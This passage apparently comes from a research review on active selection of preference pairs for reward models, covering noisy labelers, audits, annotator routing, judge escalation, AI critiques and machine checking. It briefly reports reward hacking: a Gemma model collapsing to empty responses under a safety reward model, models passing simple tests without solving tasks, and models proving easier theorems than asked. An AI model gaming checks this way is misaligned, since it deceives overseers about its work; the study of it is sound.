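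For a reward model, the second stopping rule makes more sense when two responses are practically the same than when their different merits balance.

### Experiments with unreliable labelers

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) directly tested whether active selection still helps when labels are worst on difficult items. The experiment used three small classification problems: whether a tumor is malignant, which of two classes a banknote belongs to, and whether a telescope has detected a gamma ray. A logistic regression model started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more, five at a time, either at random or on the items with its least certain predictions. Uy corrupted the new labels in two ways. In one condition, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the average error rate was the same, but errors were more common on items that a separate model rated as difficult.

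With correct labels, active selection raised average accuracy over the whole run by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tumor data, concentrating errors on difficult items instead of spreading them evenly reduced this gain by 0.8 to 1.3 points at six of the eight error rates tested. The other two datasets showed no clear difference. Even at the highest error rate tested, 30%, the average gain stayed above zero on all three datasets, although on the tumor data the gain had disappeared by the last batch.

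Difficult items could hurt an active learner because it collects more wrong labels, or because a wrong label near the boundary does more damage than one elsewhere. To separate these explanations, Uy spread errors evenly but raised the error rate until the active learner collected as many wrong labels as it had when errors were concentrated on difficult items. The concentrated errors did no detectable extra damage, and in two comparisons on the telescope data they did less damage than the evenly spread ones. This suggests that the number of wrong labels matters more than where they fall, although Uy matched the numbers only on average and only at the end of the run.

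Every item in the simulation had an error rate below 45%, so labelers were right more often than wrong on all of them. The results therefore apply to random error that is worse on difficult items, not to bias that labelers share.

Even with perfect labels, whether active selection helped depended on the measure. On the telescope data, it raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points after 120 labels. But when false alarms were limited to 10% of background events, it lowered the share of gamma rays detected by 9.2 percentage points.

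Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated imperfect teachers for robot control, where a teacher compares two short clips of a robot's movements. One teacher always prefers the better clip. Each of the others differs from that in one way:

- The stochastic teacher chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong label 10% of the time.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip.
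- The fourth teacher calls clips equal if their quality is similar.
- The fifth teacher skips a pair if both clips are bad.

Robots often learned poorly from the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Ties and skipped pairs did much less harm. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, they led to better results than labels from a teacher who always picked the better clip.

On the same task, Lee and colleagues found that rules that selected uncertain pairs did better than random selection, while a rule that selected clips only for diversity did not. The uncertain pairs included more ties, but the robot learned better behavior from them. This supports sampling near ties when labelers are allowed to call them ties. It is weaker evidence about mistakes on unusual responses, because none of the simulated teachers made more mistakes on a clip just because it was strange.

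Experiments with real labels have the opposite limitation, since researchers usually can't tell which labels are wrong. In the HH experiment in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, each pair had the same label in all 50 runs, which differed only in how the data were split between training and testing. Averaging over the runs therefore doesn't remove the effect of particular labeling mistakes.

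### Wide gaps beat uncertainty in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues used their pipeline to compare nine ways of choosing pairs of responses. The 30 language models that wrote the responses ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the choices differed greatly in quality. The most relevant methods are:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities. Despite its name, it doesn't calculate information gain.
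- Double Thompson sampling picks two responses that each have a good chance of being the best.
- MaxMinLCB picks a strong response, based on a cautious estimate, and its most dangerous rival.
- DRTS, or double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a plausible score for every response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible, comparing an optimistic score for one response with a pessimistic score for the other.
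- DeltaQwen always pairs the responses of a large and a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's is better, so it needs no labels.

The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO). They averaged each trained model's scores on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat quality. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2. All gains in the table are relative to the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

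| Method | Judge's average score, winner and loser (1–5) | Mean gain on the four tests | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.52 and 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 and 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 and 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 and 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 and 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 and 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
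| DeltaQwen | 4.55 and 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

On the four tests, the three established rules did worse than random selection, while the two new rules that select for wide gaps, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did far better. With either new rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random ones.

About half of DRTS's mean gain comes from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2, in which another AI judge compares responses. A bias shared by the two judges could inflate that part of the gain. But DRTS also gained more on mathematics problems with known answers (0.055) than random selection (0.024) or InfoMax (0.011).

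Melikidze and colleagues suggest that wide gaps work because they give a less noisy signal than close comparisons, which is plausible. Suppose each of the judge's scores has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point, and the true gaps equal the gaps in the judge's scores. The judge would then pick the better response only 65% of the time for double Thompson sampling (a gap of 0.27 points), 91% of the time for random selection (0.96 points), and almost always for DRTS (2.78 points).

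The judge, Qwen 3 235B, gave imperfect labels, agreeing with human preferences in 62.7% of the comparisons in an AlpacaEval test. The researchers had it score responses from 1 to 5 without reasoning first, then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. On an existing dataset, the judge favored the preferred response 76.7% of the time without reasoning and 73.5% with it. After reasoning, it usually put all its probability on one score, so it could no longer separate responses of similar quality.

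But wide score gaps between the two responses might help DPO even if every label were correct. DPO makes the winning response more likely relative to the losing one. With double Thompson sampling, the losers had an average score of 4.58 out of 5, so training often pushed the model away from good responses. With DRTS, training pushed it away from clearly bad responses.

Other results suggest that label noise isn't the whole explanation. DeltaQwen, which uses no judge, had the highest mean gain on the four tests. With enough data, random selection and double Thompson sampling also did much better when the models were trained with IPO or SimPO instead of DPO. If the close comparisons had mostly been mislabeled, changing the training method shouldn't have helped so much.

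InfoMax is the most relevant method for unusual responses because it favored small, older models. Melikidze and colleagues describe these models as erratic, sometimes writing good responses but often failing. If the judge had been especially bad at labeling these responses, the reward model trained on them should have performed worse than the one trained on random pairs. It did about as well, and the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that the researchers consider meaningful. The judge therefore seems to have labeled these responses reasonably well, although small models' failures may be easier to recognize than strong models' subtle errors.

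The reward-model gains for DRTS and DeltaUCB are less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the runs with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random selection. The repeated runs may have used different settings, but they make it doubtful that wide gaps produce a better reward model. The average gains on the four tests also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but were still more than twice the gain from random selection.

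### Random selection is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much less favorable conclusion about active selection. It compares random selection with a version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which selects pairs with wide predicted score gaps on high-entropy prompts. Four models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote their own responses during training. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 labeled the selected pairs, and the same judges later compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting version.

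The active rule had no consistent advantage. On prompts that test harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection was better for all three models:

| Model | Win rate, random selection | Win rate, active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | 79% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85% | 66% |
| Gemma 2B | 69% | 65% |

With the reward model Skywork as the judge, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other for Qwen3 and Gemma, and random selection was ahead by four points for Llama.

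The active rule in this experiment selected pairs with wide predicted gaps, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a rule samples near ties. Pairs with wide gaps should be easy to label if the predictions are right, which makes labeling mistakes an unlikely explanation for the rule's poor results. More likely, many of the labels just confirmed what the model already predicted, and DPO gives such labels little weight.

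DRTS also selects for wide predicted gaps, yet it did far better than random selection. The source of the responses may explain the difference. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from a very strong model with one from a very weak model, while Oh and colleagues had only responses from the model in training. Those responses probably differed much less in quality, so a wide predicted gap between two of them may often be a prediction error. This explanation fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that DRTS did substantially worse when they removed the 15 smallest models from the pool.

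Oh and colleagues also found a labeler failing on unusual responses. In one run, they trained Gemma 2B on labels from Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, and the average length of its responses fell from 206 characters to zero. By the end, every response in a sample of 16 was empty, but Beaver still rated the trained model above the starting version more than 70% of the time. Beaver may have rewarded empty responses because they can't be harmful, and more of its labels would have reinforced the mistake.

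Active selection seemed to protect Gemma from this kind of collapse. With Beaver as the judge, the model's accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection, but didn't fall with active selection. However, each method had only three runs, and the published average and standard deviation for random selection fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing, so this is weak evidence that random selection is riskier.

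Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs, labeling them and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify for such small gains, and with a fast AI judge they are clearly right. But the training settings imply about 64 new labels per cycle, so active selection adds less than three seconds of computing time per label. If a person needs several minutes to compare two long responses, even a small reduction in the number of labels would be worth the extra computing time.

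## How can a pipeline keep its labels reliable on unusual responses?

A developer should first measure whether labels get worse on the selected pairs, then choose a remedy that fits the kind of mistake they find. Most remedies reduce random error or send a pair to a more competent labeler. Few correct a bias that most labelers share, and some make that bias worse.

### An audit with two slices

The audit compares two sets of response pairs from the same pool, one drawn at random and one picked by the selection rule. Two annotators label every pair independently. They see the pairs from both sets in mixed order, so they can't tell which set a pair comes from, and fatigue affects both sets equally.

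Suppose annotators agree on 72% of the random pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 62% on the selected pairs, at the usual 5% significance level, each slice needs about 340 pairs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.62 × 0.38) / (0.72 − 0.62)² ≈ 343

If the annotators' mistakes are independent, a fall of that size means accuracy has dropped from 83% to about 74%. The audit takes about 1,360 labels, or 7% of the 20,000 in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. The pipeline can still train on the audit labels.

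Labelers also agree less on near ties, so the developer should match each selected pair with a random pair that has a similar quality gap and difference in length. A third labeler can estimate the quality gap in place of the reward model, whose scores are least certain on the selected pairs. Some pairs will have no match, so each slice has to start with more than 340 pairs.

The next step is to sort the pairs by typicality and split them into thirds. If agreement falls mainly in the least typical third, odd wording is a likely cause. Each third has only about 113 pairs per slice, which is enough to detect a fall of about 18 percentage points or more. A regression of agreement on typicality can detect smaller effects because it uses all the pairs.

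Agreement between labelers can't reveal a bias they share, so experts should also label part of each slice. With 100 expert-labeled pairs per slice, the audit can detect a fall in accuracy from 83% to about 66%. Detecting a smaller fall, to 74%, takes well over 300 pairs. Having new annotators label plain rewrites of some unusual responses would directly test the effect of the wording.

Developers can try a cheaper version on existing data. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair in MultiPref has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Developers could rank these already labeled pairs with a selection rule, as Hachey and colleagues did with their astronomy sentences, to see whether crowdworkers agree less with one another, or with the experts, on the pairs the rule ranks highest.

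### Ties and skips

In MultiPref, 26% of the labels are ties. A form without a tie option forces judges to guess on such pairs, so adding the option removes random error with almost no effort. Selecting pairs with wide quality gaps also avoids most ties. A reward model can learn from the ties that remain if the training target is a 50% chance for each response, because a tie shows that the quality gap is small. Many pipelines discard ties instead, as *ResponseRank* does for both training and testing.

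A skip option, such as a button for "I can't judge this", works only if annotators notice when a response is beyond their competence. An annotator who is convinced by a neat but false proof has no reason to skip it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) let OpenAI's contractors decline programming tasks. The contractors declined only 4%, mostly because a task was broken or not in English, yet some clearly lacked knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

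Developers can plant errors to measure how often annotators miss mistakes in unusual responses. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and record what they changed. A developer could plant the same error in a plain response and in an oddly worded one, then count how often annotators miss it, catch it or skip the task. Planting each error takes skilled work, but the developer can reuse the results to estimate each annotator's reliability.

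### Choosing the annotator together with the pair

If some annotators do much better than others on certain pairs, the pipeline can choose who labels what. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select the pair and the annotator in one step. Each annotator has a separate reliability β, the number that multiplies the score gap, for each category of prompt, such as law or mathematics. The information from a label is then the D-optimal formula with an extra factor:

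β² × p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ

On a predicted tie, an annotator with β = 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with β = 0.5, so the rule assigns close comparisons to the most reliable annotator available.

When one response is much better than the other, the formula can favor the less reliable annotator. With a score gap of three points, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better response 99.8% of the time, so the label reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. An annotator with β = 0.5 picks it 82% of the time, and that label carries nearly four times as much information. The extra information is real only if the annotator's mistakes depend on the score gap exactly as the formula assumes, and not on something else, such as odd wording.

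Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, their method estimates the reward model's parameters as precisely as any choice of pairs and annotators could. They also report that it produced better reward models and better choices among candidate responses on several preference datasets, including PRISM. The proof assumes each β is known, but a real pipeline has to estimate it from past labels.

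The same mathematics would work with bands of typicality as the categories, which would make it possible to estimate which annotators judge unusual responses well. With 50 annotators, five bands and 40 known-answer pairs for each combination, estimating those reliabilities would take 10,000 labels, although a statistical model that shares information between annotators would need fewer. The method also can't represent annotators who are usually wrong about some kind of response, because β can't be negative. Choosing among annotators doesn't help if they all share a bias against odd wording.

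For matters of taste, the aim is to hear from people with different views. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested rules for choosing one annotator at a time, such as picking the person whose past labels differ most from everyone else's. On a dataset in which 172 people judged whether chatbot responses were safe, the best rule used 38% fewer labels than training on the full set. Picking annotators at random reduced the number by 37%, so nearly all of the reduction came from asking one person at a time. Choosing annotators by rule did improve predictions of the majority label. On a dataset of tweets with about four labels each, the reduction was at most 6%, and van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach needs a large and diverse pool of annotators.

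### Escalating when a judge is unsure

AI judges can label most pairs cheaply if they pass the difficult ones on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a small, cheap judge. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no AI label.

The program sets each threshold using about 500 pairs that people have labeled. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the target. With 300 pairs above the threshold, a target of at most 15% disagreement and 90% confidence, the judge can disagree with people on only about 36 pairs, or 12%.

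On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system reached the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but it labeled only 63% of the pairs. People would have to label the other 37%. An active pipeline would probably have to send people a larger share, since its selection rule is likely to pick many pairs that judges are unsure about.

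People also disagreed more about the pairs the system skipped. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each pair and measured the share that matched the majority. The average was 90% on the pairs the system labeled and 82% on those it skipped. With so few labels per pair, random guessing would give 69–75%, so 82% is weaker agreement than it looks. Escalation therefore often sends people pairs that they disagree about, because of either taste or difficulty.

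Judges tend to be overconfident, so the method prompts the judge up to five times, each time with labeled examples from a different annotator, and averages the stated probabilities. For GPT-4 on one test set, this reduced the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. Using the same examples with random labels reduced it to 0.11, so most of the improvement came from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real annotators. Five prompts cost more than four times as much as one and raised the share of labeled pairs by only about two percentage points.

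The guarantee holds if the pairs used to set the threshold resemble the ones that come later. Jung and colleagues found that it still held when the later responses came from different models. Active selection may cause a larger shift because it chooses responses unlike those already labeled. Setting the threshold on the audit's slice of selected pairs would reduce this problem, as long as the developer updates the slice when the selection rule starts choosing new kinds of pairs. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so a judge that shares the annotators' bias against odd wording will easily meet it despite that bias.

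### Catching confident mistakes

Escalation doesn't catch a judge's confident mistakes. *CoAct* describes a pipeline that checks for them. A model answers each problem eight times and labels its own pair, with the most common answer as the winner and the least common as the loser. If the answers are inconsistent, the pair goes to an oracle. The pipeline also sends the oracle some consistent pairs, those whose problems are furthest, in the model's feature space, from problems on which the oracle has confirmed the model's label.

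In the fourth round of training a Llama model, 83–87% of the confident pairs chosen by distance had the wrong label, as did 70–74% of those chosen for their relatively low consistency. Randomly chosen pairs were wrong much less often. This is good evidence that confident AI labels are worse on unfamiliar problems, though the model was weak, solving only 14% of the competition mathematics problems and 16% of the physics problems in the final tests. The grade-school result is stronger evidence, because 83% of the labels on pairs chosen by distance were wrong even though the model could solve 44% of those problems.

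But most of the pipeline's gains didn't come from finding these mistakes. The table shows the Llama model's test accuracy after four rounds of 300 oracle labels each.

| Training data | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels on random pairs | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Oracle labels, best rival selection rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Oracle labels, CoAct's selection | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
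| CoAct with AI labels and new problems added | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct's selection did worse than the best competing method on all three tests when it used only oracle labels. CoAct's advantage came from adding the model's own labels and new problems the model wrote.

According to a theorem in the paper, if these AI labels are wrong at random with probability ε, N of them are worth N × (1 − 2ε)² correct labels. At a 30% error rate, 10,000 AI labels are worth 1,600 correct ones, and at 45%, only 100. The theorem doesn't cover shared bias.

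The paper presents the pipeline as cooperation between people and AI, but the oracle was GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers. So the experiments don't show whether people would have labeled the unfamiliar problems correctly.

### Do labelers fail on different pairs?

Routing and panels work best when the labelers make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each 90% accurate. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of pairs. Error consistency, a standard measure of shared mistakes, is kappa calculated from the actual percentage, with 82% as the chance level. If the judges are both right or both wrong on 94% of pairs, error consistency is 0.67. When the first judge is wrong, the second is then also wrong 70% of the time, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent. Even a router that sent all of the first judge's mistakes to the second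 would fix only 30% of them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to account for the models' probabilities and distinguish between different wrong answers. They applied it to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

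These models are old, and multiple-choice questions differ from response pairs. But the result fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that three frontier judges made more strongly correlated errors than ten weaker ones. Stronger judges are still usually the better choice because they make fewer mistakes, but adding more of them provides less protection than it seems to.

Judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this in all nine judges they tested, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Choosing a judge from a different company than the model in training is therefore sensible, but it isn't enough if the two models still make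 similar mistakes.

Training on the labels may also work better when the labeler and the model make different mistakes. In 12 pairings of a weak supervisor with a stronger student, the student gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

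People may fail on different items than AI judges do, since annotators did far better than GPT-5 on Roy and colleagues' misleading images. But people disagreed more about the pairs that Jung and colleagues' judges skipped, which suggests that some items are hard for both. A developer can measure this overlap by using the audit's expert labels to check how often annotators are right on pairs that the AI judge got wrong.

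### AI critiques for annotators

A critique can help annotators who lack time or knowledge by pointing to a specific problem they can check. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write such critiques of programs. It found far more of the bugs inserted into the programs than contractors did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who used its critiques found more problems than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone.

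The most relevant test used ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, so they were unlike CriticGPT's training data. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique and reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

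This method found four times as many bad answers per hundred reviews. But the two groups of answers were different, since the 24% counts only answers that the critic had flagged. Part of the improvement may come from giving people worse answers to review and part from helping them see the errors, and the comparison can't separate the two.

The critic also reports bugs that don't exist, and an annotator who can't check a response may be unable to check the critique either. If many annotators believe the same false critique, they will share a bias instead of making random errors. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critiques could introduce consistent new biases, and they didn't test whether training on the assisted labels produces a better model. A pipeline could limit the risk by showing critiques for a random half of the pairs and comparing the annotators' labels in both halves with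 expert labels. It could also include a few deliberately false critiques to see how often annotators accept them.

### Correcting labels after collection

When several people have labeled each pair, a developer can give more weight to the reliable ones. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from the labels themselves. Their program guesses the correct label for every pair, calculates how often each annotator gives it, and then updates its guesses to favor the more accurate annotators. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle, and discards pairs that appear to be ties. The remaining pairs get a training weight of

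weight = ½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1), where s = 1 − H(reliability-weighted vote)

H is entropy in bits, so s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The constant λ controls how much the weights differ. The weighting is fairly gentle when λ = 1, since a 3–2 vote counts 58% as much as a 5–0 vote if the annotators are equally reliable.

On MultiPref, the reliability method raised a Llama model's win rate on a set of difficult user requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence raised it to 45.2%. With a Qwen model, the reliability method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also increased the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, so an active pipeline that selects near ties would discard many of the pairs it had paid people to label.

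Reliability weighting is risky when annotators share a bias. If two of three annotators always mark down odd wording and the third judges the content correctly, the program will probably treat the third as unreliable. A unanimous wrong verdict gets the highest possible weight. Adding pairs with known answers would help with this. The method also gives each annotator one overall reliability score, so it can't represent someone who is careful with ordinary responses and poor with strange ones. Estimating reliability separately for each level of typicality would help with that.

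Other methods leave individual labels alone and correct a total, such as the share of a model's responses that are harmful. Suppose an AI judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If it flags 30% of all responses, the true share of harmful ones is

(0.30 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 14%

These error rates may not apply to unusual responses. Suppose the judge flags 40% of a group of strange responses. The overall error rates would imply that 29% of the group is harmful. But if the judge catches 80% of the harmful responses in that group and wrongly flags 35% of the harmless ones, the true share is 11%.

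*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates separately for groups of responses, sorted by the judge's confidence. These estimates are unstable when there are few human labels, so the method restricts each error rate to a plausible range. If people have labeled 50 responses as harmful and the judge caught 45 of them, the range for its detection rate is about 83–93%. The method then finds the share of harmful responses and the error rates within those ranges that best fit both the human labels and the much larger set of judge labels.

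This method reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method, mostly when human labels were scarce. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so at best 100 human labels gave about the same accuracy as 140 would with the existing method. However, ranges that are too narrow can bias the result. A pipeline could use this method, with groups based on typicality instead of confidence, to estimate where an AI judge is too unreliable to label pairs on its own.

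### Checking by machine

A trusted reference answer makes a labeler's task easier, and for some responses a program can replace the labeler. It can check the factors of 221 in the strange limerick by multiplying them. The neat but false proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime would fail in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Neither check depends on how familiar the wording is, so using a program removes typicality bias as well as mistakes caused by a labeler's lack of competence.

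Most of the work in automatic checking is preparation. Someone has to translate an ordinary proof into Lean's formal language before Lean can check it. AI systems can do much of this translation, but a failed translation doesn't show that the original proof is wrong. Programs need tests, and Wen and colleagues' models learned to pass simple tests without solving the task. No such check exists for a birthday message or a plan for an untried chemical reaction, so people still need to judge those responses.

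Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is the one the user asked about. If the user asked for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, Lean will accept a correct proof that covers only 0 to 39, and a person has to notice the difference. If training rewards any proof that Lean accepts, a model can learn to prove easier statements instead, so the pipeline should set the formal statement before the model writes its proof.
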